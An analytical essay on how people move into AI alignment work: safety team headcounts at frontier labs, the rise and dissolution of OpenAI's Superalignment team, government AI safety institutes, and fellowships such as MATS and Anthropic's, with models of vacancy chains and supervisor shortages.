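Google DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016. The team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, so it almost doubled, from somewhere between 16 and 26 people to between 30 and 50. In an early 2025 recruitment post, Google DeepMind guessed that Anthropic's safety team was substantially larger than its own.

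Anthropic is the hardest of the three to count, because it was founded to work on safety. Seven former OpenAI employees started the company in 2021, and most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Its first jobs therefore went mostly to people who were already worried about AI, many of whom already worked on safety. Later recruits had more varied backgrounds. Contrary Research quotes Dario Amodei as saying in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year, and had focused on hiring senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast. It now employs more than 5,000 people, but has not said how many work on alignment.

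In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) compared investment in safety roles at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI to a rounding error. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at the four companies in March 2026, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

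OpenAI can't have gone from 15 safety researchers to 200 in six months, so most of the difference must come from what each person counted. The lower figure covers research on the long-term problem. The column didn't define a safety role, so its higher figure may include staff who test products before release or stop customers from misusing them. The lower figures are closer to the number of people doing alignment research, though several readers of the 2025 estimate thought it was too low for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

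Even safety teams that are growing may have shrunk as a share of their companies' staff. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by roughly 97% a year, so a safety team there would have to nearly double every year to keep its share. A team that grows more slowly has fewer experienced people to check each new model, but the company's growth also creates a bigger pool of researchers who could transfer to safety without changing employer.

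If a typical frontier researcher costs $1 million a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a team of 30 to 50 would cost Google $30 million to $50 million a year, not counting computing. By Transformer's narrow count, Open Philanthropy gave about $12 million to technical alignment projects in 2024. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 post that it was unsure whether it or Open Philanthropy had spent more on technical AGI safety over the years. Much of the money for alignment research therefore doesn't appear in lists of grants.

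### How Superalignment recruited, and how it ended

OpenAI made the most public attempt to recruit machine learning researchers into alignment. In July 2023 it started the Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on the rest of the problem with enormous computing power. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) called aligning such systems fundamentally a machine learning problem, and told successful researchers who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch".

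The first members came from OpenAI's existing alignment team, led by Jan Leike, and from the company's other teams. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, made alignment his main research focus and led the new team with Leike. Bowen Baker, another OpenAI researcher, had trained agents to play hide-and-seek and Minecraft before he took up the new team's work. He was still doing safety research in 2025, when he led a study of how to monitor models' written reasoning.

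At least some of the outside recruits already worked on alignment. Collin Burns, for example, had studied ways to find out whether a model internally represents a statement as true, regardless of what it tells the user, while at Berkeley. OpenAI never published how many people responded to the appeal to newcomers, or how many it hired.

The other attraction was OpenAI's promise to give the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to use over four years. People often shortened this to "20% of OpenAI's compute", which is a much bigger promise. Suppose OpenAI had contracted for 100 million chip-hours by July 2023. The team would then get 20 million chip-hours, or 5 million a year. If OpenAI used 100 million chip-hours in the first year and doubled its use every year after that, the team's share would fall from 5% to about 0.6% by the fourth year.

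The team seems to have received even less than this. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the 20%. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it.

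Computing power isn't always the main shortage. Google DeepMind said in early 2025 that none of its safety team's projects was short of it. The team's leader thought that increasing staff by a given percentage, up to 25%, would do about ten times as much good as increasing computing power by the same percentage. He was recruiting at the time, so he had a reason to describe the supply as generous. The contrast with OpenAI suggests that applicants should ask how much computing power a team actually used last year and who can take it away.

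Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that by August 2024 only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were left. He thought that people had given up individually rather than left together. Kokotajlo had resigned in April and strongly criticised the company, but he had worked alongside these people. OpenAI's reply to Fortune defended its safety record but gave no other figure.

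Most of those whose next jobs are public stayed in AI safety, and Anthropic hired more of them than anyone else. Leike went there to lead a new alignment team. Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu and Jonathan Uesato also joined Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, joined too but left within a year for a start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence. Kokotajlo started the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. He told Goldman that some who remained at OpenAI moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

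Suppose a researcher had paid the $250,000 switching cost from the earlier example to join the team at its start. If she had returned to her old subject when the team closed, she would have paid $300,000 per year of alignment work. If she had moved to Anthropic and stayed in the field for a total of five years, the cost would have been $50,000 a year. When there are several employers, a researcher who loses one job can more easily find another in alignment, which should make people more willing to switch. In 2016, only a handful of places hired alignment researchers, so losing a job could easily have meant leaving the field.

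### Transfers inside companies

Researchers can transfer into safety work without changing their beliefs or getting a pay rise. In the earlier example, moving to a nearby topic cost $10,000 a year, and even the unpersuaded researchers valued safety work at $20,000, so all of them would accept a transfer at equal pay. If a reorganisation abolishes an engineer's job, she may accept a transfer she doesn't want, because her best alternative is to look for work elsewhere.

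When frontier companies need people to put safety research into products, they mostly transfer their own engineers, who already know the systems. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that these companies treat research and implementation as separate jobs. An implementation engineer might have to reduce a model's harmful answers without making it worse at writing code or following instructions. Outsiders have a better chance at research jobs, especially if they are strongly committed to the mission or know a speciality such as evaluating language models.

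In 2024 Google's safety team did much of the company's work on severe risks from new models. Two years later, Shah and Farquhar write, a huge number of teams across the company share that work. They mention probes, which are small classifiers that detect misuse from a model's internal signals and affect many parts of Google's systems. Most engineers who install a probe probably return to other work, so they haven't switched to alignment research and don't appear in counts of the safety team, but some will have made safety their new speciality.

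Outside applicants to Google DeepMind's safety team have to show more conviction than the company's own engineers, who can transfer in even if they are indifferent to AGI risk. In 2026 the company said that the team accepts that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's survival, and that it especially wants recruits who agree. It asks applicants whose careers don't already show this to explain why they want to "pivot". The team is less demanding about background knowledge. Its 2025 post said that applicants needn't have read hundreds of papers and blog posts about alignment, and that research scientists didn't need a doctorate if they had equivalent skill. Newcomers to the field can therefore get in, but they would have to hide their opinion if they weren't persuaded of the risk.

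Transfers can also take people out of safety teams, and OpenAI's reorganisations are easy to misread. In February 2026 the company disbanded its Mission Alignment group, moved the seven members to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. 苗 (2026) reports in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* that only six members moved, to research and product teams, and that the group had been Superalignment's successor.

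The original reports don't support that description. Platformer says OpenAI created the group in September 2024 to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Data Phoenix adds that the group explained the mission to staff and the public, and was supposed to keep the company's conduct consistent with it. This work differs from research on controlling superintelligent systems, and the group had only a handful of members. Its closure may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it shouldn't count as the loss of another alignment research team.

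A bigger change came in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left and OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, but according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now lead the work on biological and cyber risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Someone who counted safety staff by team name could have recorded a large fall that month, although the same people were doing much the same work.

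Senior departures are easier to follow. 苗 counts Heidecke as the sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years. One of the others, Andrea Vallone, who had started a research team on how models should behave, went to Anthropic's alignment team. Miles Brundage and Steven Adler left for nonprofit work on AI safety. Adler later co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Safety researchers disagree sharply about which employers make things better, so a vacancy at Anthropic may attract some of them and repel others.

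### Government institutes

The British government quickly became a major employer of safety researchers. In 2023 it gave £100 million to a new Frontier AI Taskforce, and that November turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute, now the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the science department, so its staff are civil servants. But the government let it recruit more like a start-up, with the extra pay for technical skill described earlier and priority access to Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer in Bristol. It had just over 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and has since advertised a technical staff of more than 100.

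Companies also give the institute access to their models before release. This may be the institute's biggest attraction for researchers who want to study the most capable systems without working for their developers. The work is mostly evaluation, though, and civil servants usually can't retrain the models they test or publish everything they find.

Many of the AI Security Institute's senior recruits had worked on safety or AI policy before. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind. Earlier, at OpenAI, he had proposed a well-known alignment method in which two AI systems debate and a person judges. Jade Leung left OpenAI's governance team to join the institute and became its chief technology officer. In September 2026 the government made her the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed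 Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Some recruits came from universities and had worked on subjects further from alignment. Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor known for methods of estimating the uncertainty in neural networks' predictions, became research director of the original taskforce. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, took charge of research on AI's effects on society, including large experiments on whether chatbots can change people's political opinions. Both kept their university positions, so they gave up little by joining and could easily go back. By the strict definition, a professor who works for the government two days a week hasn't switched. Persuasion research also isn't alignment research, although governments may need it just as much.

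In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still expanded its alignment team, and that July it launched the Alignment Project. Some of the team's expertise has since moved to Resolution with Irving.

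In October 2026 the UK government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, more than the taskforce's entire starting budget (*UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, Hürriyet Daily News). The announcement followed security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, another case of funding increasing as concern about AI grew.

The American institute had a similar purpose but far less money. The Biden administration set it up in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for its first year. It chose Paul Christiano, already one of the most established researchers in alignment, as head of AI safety. He had led alignment research at OpenAI, helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, and founded the Alignment Research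 Center, a nonprofit.

In December 2023 the government's personnel office let federal agencies use direct hiring for several AI jobs, which lets them skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for military veterans. Direct hiring saves months but doesn't raise the pay limit, and a machine learning researcher with a company offer is more likely to object to the pay than to the wait.

The risks of a government post became clear in early 2025. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February and later joined Anthropic. News outlets then reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are in their first year or two and have little job protection. NIST dismissed far fewer. But almost everyone at a new institute is on probation, so the people who had just changed jobs to join were the easiest to dismiss.

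In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to work on voluntary standards, demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and foreign AI systems. In one of its first large publications under the new name, the centre compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. An expert in testing models could still do much the same job there, but someone who wanted to study how to align future systems would find little encouragement in the new instructions. Outside estimates put the staff at around ten in 2025, fewer than in some university alignment groups.

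Other countries have created fewer research jobs. Canada budgeted C$50 million over five years for its institute, but much of the research takes place in universities, so for a Canadian professor the programme works more like a grant than a job. Singapore based its institute at a university research centre, and South Korea put one inside an existing state laboratory and chose a professor of information security to run it. The European Union's AI Office planned for more than 140 staff, but it enforces a law, and many of its staff are lawyers, economists and administrators. Australia announced an institute in late 2025 with about A$30 million.

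### New people or the same people

The best-known recruits to these jobs mostly came from other safety jobs. Google DeepMind writes that former members of its team now work full-time on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI, UK AISI and elsewhere. These moves can still bring new people into the field, because the old employer may fill the vacancy with someone new.

Sociologists call this a vacancy chain. Suppose a share *q* of safety jobs goes to people who already have one, and employers refill a share *r* of the jobs those people leave. The average number of newcomers that each new post eventually brings in is then

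*newcomers per new post = (1 − q) ÷ (1 − q × r)*

When an existing safety researcher takes a new post, their old job may be refilled by a newcomer or by another safety researcher, who leaves a vacancy in turn. If existing safety researchers get 70% of jobs and employers refill 90% of the vacancies, each new post brings in on average 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.9), or about 0.8 newcomers. The 0.3 is the chance that a newcomer gets the first job, and the division adds the chances further down the chain. The average falls to about 0.46 if employers refill half the vacancies, and to 0.3 if they refill none.

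What an employer does after researchers leave matters as much as whom the next employer hires. Google DeepMind lost researchers to its rivals, but its safety team almost doubled between the start of 2023 and August 2024, so it must have replaced them and hired more. By contrast, the researchers who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 came from a team that no longer existed, and the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI fell by nearly half. Those moves mostly shifted researchers from one company to the other, so the field as a whole grew little.

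No employer has published what share of its safety recruits were new to the subject. MATS Research found that, when hiring, organisations rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a reference from a safety researcher they trust. That favours people already in the field, so *q* is probably high for research jobs. It is probably lower for implementation jobs, since companies fill those with their own engineers, few of whom had a safety job before. News coverage also gives a biased picture, because newspapers report when the head of a safety team changes employer but not when a software engineer with no public record joins the team.

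The large chains therefore probably end with junior researchers and with engineers who transfer from other teams. Some posts that could start a chain never open. Several large, established organisations told MATS Research that they had the capacity to take on more people, but that their own bureaucracies limited how many they could employ. Foundation grants can't easily raise those limits, and neither can researchers who change their minds about the risk.

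## Paid fellowships and the shortage of supervisors

A fellowship lets a newcomer try alignment research for a few months before deciding whether to leave her old field. If the project goes well, her mentor can recommend her based on having worked with her, the kind of evidence safety employers trust most. Afterwards she may get a job, a grant or a longer fellowship, or return to her old field.

### What a trial involves and costs

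The best-documented programme is MATS, whose name now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. According to MATS, candidates start with short essays and a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to do experimental work then take one or two standard assessments, and the coding one lasts three to five hours. Applicants who pass this stage apply to particular mentors, who often set their own tests and then rank the people they want. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on the MATS application, 13 of them on questions from individual mentors' groups, and not getting an offer.

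Fellows in the winter 2027 MATS cohort will spend 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, working on a project with a mentor from an organisation such as Google DeepMind or Redwood Research. MATS will pay them $6,400 a month, cover housing, meals and travel, and provide up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. More than 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get another 6 to 12 months, paid at $7,680 a month.

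Anthropic announced its own programme in December 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now lasts four months, and Anthropic says more than 200 fellows have taken part. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and usually try to publish the results. Each fellow gets about $15,000 a month for computing. For its 2026 cohorts, the company advertised a stipend of $3,850 a week, equivalent to about $200,000 a year.

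Fellowships are a cheap way for people early in their careers to test a change of subject, but a very expensive one for the best-paid researchers, who give up far more salary. A postdoc on $50,000 a year makes about $11,500 in 12 weeks, so a MATS stipend of $19,200 would raise her pay even before counting the free housing. A company scientist on $1 million a year makes about $230,000 in the same time, so she would lose about $210,000 in pay, nearly as much as the $250,000 switching cost in the earlier example. Her employer also might not keep her job open.

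### Students and switchers

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives a full count for summer 2026, its largest cohort.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a test or interview, or ranked | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

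In summer 2022, when MATS first took open applications, it accepted 33% of applicants. It now has more than 17 applicants for every offer, so a higher stipend would mostly increase the number of people turned away, unless it attracted a different kind of applicant.

Few of the people who get in seem to be experienced machine learning researchers. MATS reports that 48% of the 63 people in its winter 2023–24 cohort were studying for a degree and 10%, about six people, had a doctorate. Among alumni who answered a survey in 2024, 20% had a doctorate. Even at that rate, about 24 of the 120 fellows in summer 2026 would have had doctorates, some presumably in mathematics or physics.

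A doctoral student who drops a machine learning thesis to work on alignment has switched fields, but a student whose first job is in alignment has not. One MATS alumnus paused a doctorate to join Anthropic and study how misalignment arises, which would count as a switch if the doctorate was in machine learning.

The applicants have become more qualified. The share at doctoral level rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. Their number grew from about 240 to about 360, although the category probably includes students who hadn't finished their doctorates.

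Anthropic's programme has moved towards beginners. Anthropic first said it was focused on helping "mid-career technical professionals" move into safety research, though it was open to others. It now tells candidates that they don't need a doctorate or machine learning experience. By September 2026, USC Viterbi's careers office was advertising the programme to engineering students (*Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, 2026). Anthropic's results don't separate experienced researchers from recent graduates, so they don't show how many people switched into safety research.

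### Where fellows go afterwards

MATS says that 75% of the alumni who finished its program before 2026 now work in AI safety or security, down from the figure of about 80% it gave when recruiting for summer 2026. Recent graduates have had less time to find work, which may explain the fall, but jobs may also have become harder to get.

More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows have joined the company full-time to work on safety. If most of the 200 fellows have finished, that is around 70 people, a large number compared with the outside estimate of 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic in September 2025. The fellowship seems to be one of the company's main ways to hire, and a four-month trial gives it far more evidence about a candidate than an interview would.

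In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni from nine fellowships and estimated that around 80% were still in AI safety. Clay treats the figure as a rough indication, since it relied partly on AI tools and on quick personal judgements about what counts as safety work. People who left the field may also be less likely to list the fellowship on their profiles. About 11% of the alumni went on to do another fellowship.

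"Working in safety" can also mean working alone on a short grant. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said they did alignment work, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% as independent researchers. One former fellow who had applied for safety jobs for years wrote that living on short grants had become too stressful. Another had gone back to a university post working on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time.

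Fellows who stayed for an extension in spring 2024 had particular trouble finding employers. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6% of the group had joined technical safety organisations. Another 33% were doing independent research, and 17% had no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of one who succeeded. Anthropic's programme didn't exist yet, and the market has grown since then.

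### What fellows would have done otherwise

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows how they might have spent those months without the programme. The most common answer, at 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% chose the same research with a mentor. Fellows could choose several answers, so between 24% and 37% might have done alignment research anyway. 21% might have worked at a technology company on something else. This group is the most likely to include machine learning researchers who switched to alignment, although many technology jobs don't involve machine learning research.

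The 2024 survey is more favourable to MATS, with 78% saying that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. But "possibly" is a weak claim, and the combined figure doesn't show how many people answered "probably". The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post. Some alumni thought that MATS had only made their work appear sooner, by more than six months for 10% of them and by one to six months for 14%. Speeding up work is a benefit, and MATS regards it as a main purpose of the programme, but it doesn't permanently add anyone to the field.

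Only 72 of roughly 157 alumni (46%) answered. If those who didn't answer were half as likely to be in alignment as those who did, the true share doing alignment work was about 57%, not 78%. Respondents may also have answered favorably because they were grateful or still needed references from people at MATS. When they imagined their careers without MATS, they may have forgotten that they could have joined another fellowship, or that another applicant would have taken their place. MATS itself warns that the answers to a later alumni survey came mainly from engaged and successful people and should count as an upper bound.

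Thirty per cent of respondents said they would have come without a stipend. They came for the mentor, the other fellows and the chance to concentrate on research. MATS had already cut its pay from $40 to $30 an hour after earlier alumni said they would have accepted less. The current stipend of $6,400 a month works out to $40 an hour again, based on 160 hours of work. But the survey reached only people who had managed to attend, and working unpaid for ten weeks is much easier than doing so for a year.

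A better test would follow the applicants who just missed a place, as suggested earlier for the Alignment Project, but none of the main fellowships has published one. MATS put 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, and they may have been nearly as good as the 126 who got offers, because selection is quite imprecise. MATS (2026) found that in three earlier cohorts, information from the application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, and a coding test that strongly predicted who got in didn't predict those ratings at all. Those figures cover only people who got in, so selection is probably better at separating strong applicants from weak ones than at ranking the strong ones.

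One cohort would be small for this comparison. Suppose 75% of those with offers and 60% of those on the waiting list were in safety jobs 18 months later. The margin of error on the 15-point gap would be about 14 points either way, so MATS could barely distinguish the gap from chance. Combining several cohorts or programmes would solve this.

### Why more money may not add places

Fellowships train newcomers, but employers then need someone to direct their work. MATS Research found in interviews in late 2025 that technical organisations were short of senior people who could do this. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so even employers with money to spend mainly hire people who can plan their own research and need little supervision.

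BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, heard much the same from more than ten hiring managers. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that their main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. Both organisations train people for the field, which gives them a reason to describe it as short of talent. But MATS's finding that employers can't absorb many juniors is more believable because it is awkward for MATS, whose own fellows are mostly junior. The report summarises interview impressions and doesn't measure how many posts the shortage leaves empty.

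The number of newcomers a field can take on is then

*newcomers = the smaller of (budget ÷ cost of each newcomer) and (supervisors × newcomers each can supervise).*

In an invented example, each newcomer costs $100,000 a year and each senior researcher can supervise three newcomers. The budget covers only the newcomers, because employers already pay the senior researchers.

| Supervisors | Budget | Newcomers the budget could pay for | Newcomers the seniors could supervise | Newcomers taken on |
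|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $6M | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | $12M | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | $6M | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| 40 | $12M | 120 | 120 | 120 |

With 20 supervisors, doubling the budget adds no places and leaves $6 million unspent. Employers could use that money to double the newcomers' pay, but doing so wouldn't add places either.

Training more supervisors takes years. Suppose each newcomer needs a year of supervision, and one in ten becomes a supervisor three years after starting. The first 60 newcomers then produce six new supervisors at the start of the fourth year, and if each takes three newcomers, places rise from 60 to 78. Places reach 96 in the fifth year and 114 in the sixth, and pass 120 only in the seventh, even if nobody leaves. In this example, a foundation that doubled its budget today would wait six years for places to double.

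Recruiting people who can already supervise is quicker. If employers spent the unused money on professors at $600,000 a year, each supervising three newcomers, they could afford six professors and 18 newcomers for $5.4 million. That averages $225,000 for each of the 24 people, so a salary that looks extravagant for one researcher may be reasonable for a supervisor. A professor from another part of machine learning would need time to learn the field before she could give much useful advice. A supervisor hired from another safety organisation could start at once, but her old employer would lose the three places she supervised there.

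Fellowships can avoid some of this shortage by using supervisors who work elsewhere. MATS doesn't pay its mentors, most of whom have full-time research jobs at other organizations, and it gives each fellow a research manager to help with planning. It had 20 mentors for 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, and 100 mentors for 120 fellows in summer 2026, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The number of fellows per mentor therefore fell from about three to about one. MATS can evidently find people willing to mentor for 12 weeks, but good mentors are harder to find. For winter 2026, it accepted only 27% of those who offered.

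Fellows also learn a great deal from each other. In the 2024 survey, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part, and 72% said the same of their mentors. Funding can easily add more peers. SPAR, which is remote and part-time and pays no stipend, took about 300 people in one round, although less attention from mentors probably leaves fewer of them ready for a job afterwards.

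Employers suggested ways to make hiring less risky. Some told MATS Research that a three-month project was too short to show whether someone can do good research without close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. A standard written evaluation from each mentor would also help, because nearly everyone gets a good academic reference. These changes would help employers find the juniors who need the least supervision, but wouldn't let them take on the rest.

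### AI tools and junior research work

The employers also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, between late 2027 and late 2030. Some teams at frontier companies already gave AI agents whole features to build, and found that experienced engineers used these tools much better than beginners. An experienced engineer notices badly designed code and tells the agent how to fix it, while a junior engineer often accepts it and somebody has to rewrite it later.

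In MATS's 2024 report on hiring needs, technical organisations mostly wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly on an existing research plan. Most thought that people who invent new lines of research would become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked whether anyone had checked the report's predictions, MATS Research replied that it hadn't done so formally. The forecast is plausible, but fellowships shouldn't rely on its timing.

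AI could either raise or lower the number of newcomers each senior researcher supervises. If AI tools answered newcomers' routine questions, a senior researcher might be able to guide five people instead of three, but if agents did the junior work, she might want only one. In the invented example with 20 supervisors, taking one newcomer each would cut places from 60 to 20, and the number of newcomers who later become supervisors would fall from six a year to two. Each employer would save money by hiring fewer beginners, but a few years later all of them would find it harder to hire senior researchers.

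### Too many candidates and too few

MATS turned away more than 2,000 applicants in summer 2026, including 678 whose applications had reached the mentors, while organisations were searching for people to lead research. Most of the rejected applicants can't fill those jobs because they have never run or supervised a research project. Employers can therefore be short of researchers despite the long queue for fellowships, but their unfilled senior posts aren't a reason to fund more fellowships.

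Experience doesn't always get people a job in AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring. One organisation received 670 applications for one post, and a hiring manager said that at least 20 candidates in each round looked qualified straight away. Yet posts stayed open for months, and some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. One senior candidate went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

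Most of these candidates came from fields such as law, policy and operations, so their experience is better evidence of how cautiously safety organisations hire than of the supply of machine learning researchers. Some caution is sensible, since a poor supervisor wastes her juniors' time as well as her own. But if each senior researcher could supervise three newcomers, the field would lose 24 months of their work, as well as her own, by leaving her post empty for eight months.

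## What researchers say would move them, and what did

Counts of applicants and vacancies leave out the machine learning researchers who never apply. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. In conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented the main arguments about risk from advanced AI and asked the researchers what they thought. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from submissions to two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and found the other five through recommendations. About two-thirds worked only in universities, and the largest group, 38 people, were doctoral students.

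### Interest in 2022

Of the 55 people who answered Gates's question about working on alignment, three already did such work and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said that they would need to learn more first, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. The summary of the results groups research questions with incentives, so it's unclear how many people had money in mind.

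Researchers who weren't interested tended to see alignment as a problem for other people, given their own priorities and skills. Some wanted to see examples of the risk in existing systems first, and others felt too far from the forefront of AI research to be useful. Funders' calls for proposals and collections such as Levine's now make specific questions easier to find.

Gates later suggested that many interviewees thought they were being asked whether they had enough freedom to fit in an alignment project close to their current research, which is a much smaller commitment than switching to alignment. Gates also had no job or grant to offer, so the answers can't show how they would have responded to a real offer.

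Accepting the argument for alignment research seemed to make no difference to interest. Gates asked whether interviewees agreed that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty people answered both this question and the one about working on alignment. The published percentages imply these numbers:

| View of the argument | Not interested | Interested | Already working on alignment | Interested or working |
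|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted it (37 people) | 25 | 9 | 3 | 32% |
| Did not accept it (13 people) | 9 | 4 | 0 | 31% |

This doesn't show that belief is irrelevant, mainly because Gates tended not to ask sceptics about working on alignment, to avoid frustrating them. Gates got an answer from 67% of those who accepted the argument but only 33% of those who didn't, and the sceptics who answered were probably the most sympathetic. If the other 27 would all have said no, the interested group would have been 10% of sceptics.

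The group was also very small. If one of the thirteen sceptics had answered differently, the 31% would have been 23% or 38%, and the true share among similar sceptics could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 61%. Sceptics were also counted as accepting the argument if they called it valid at any point in the conversation, even if they didn't think it important enough to change careers.

Beliefs about when advanced AI would arrive seem to have mattered more. The later a researcher expected it, the less interested in alignment research they tended to be, and the three who already worked on alignment all thought it could arrive within 50 years. Of the 21 people who thought it would never arrive, only about five said whether they were interested, and none were. This is weaker evidence, because five people who were as interested as everyone else would all say no by chance about one time in nine.

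Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the arguments about risk. This was one of many correlations in the data, so it may be a coincidence. If it's real, the researchers who are easiest to persuade also tend to have the best alternative job offers, so they would be expensive to recruit.

Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees five to six months later, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 (15%) said it had led them to take any new action at work. Seven of the 28 people who had said they weren't interested in alignment research acted, compared with none of the 11 who had said they were. If the interested people had been as likely to act as the uninterested ones, there would have been about a 4% chance that none of them did.

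"New action" could mean something as small as involving a colleague, and an odd result in such a small sample may be partly chance. Still, a recruiter who had considered the interested researchers likely recruits would have been disappointed. The interviews changed many more beliefs than actions, as one would expect if researchers have to value alignment work highly before they will move into it.

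### Surveys of belief and of practical needs

More recent surveys also find a lot of mild agreement. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The survey also found that 42% thought artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about, which would give them little reason to switch to alignment research. About 90% of the people invited didn't respond, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

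Open questions give a different impression. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries to answer the question "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. The team concluded that existential threat was not the researchers' main concern. A researcher may agree that a risk deserves attention when someone else raises it, yet rarely think about it otherwise.

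Younger researchers may be easier to persuade. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* finds that in a large 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, people with up to five years' experience saw greater risks from advanced AI than more experienced people did. Gates's interviews, however, showed little difference by age. Doctoral students also lose least by changing subject, so even if many recruits were young, that wouldn't show whether they joined because they were persuaded or because switching was easy.

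The same analysis covers one of the few surveys about practical needs, run in early 2021 by AI Safety Support, a charity for people entering the field. Academics were less concerned about funding than industry professionals were. They mostly wanted reading lists, overviews and project ideas, while industry professionals wanted jobs, internships and fellowships. The difference makes sense because an academic can often try a new subject while keeping her salary, but a company employee may have to leave her job.

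The survey doesn't show that academics would ignore a good job offer. Only 31 academics answered the question about what would help, and the survey's organiser guessed that half of all respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and so were already interested in the subject. The organiser also recalled that a substantial share asked for help that already existed, so better publicity might have helped them as much as more money.

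In another survey, from an introductory course on AI safety, only two of 61 respondents planned to look for funding. Most planned to look for a job, an internship or a fellowship. All of these usually provide an income, so the result is better evidence of how newcomers hoped to be paid than of whether pay mattered to them.

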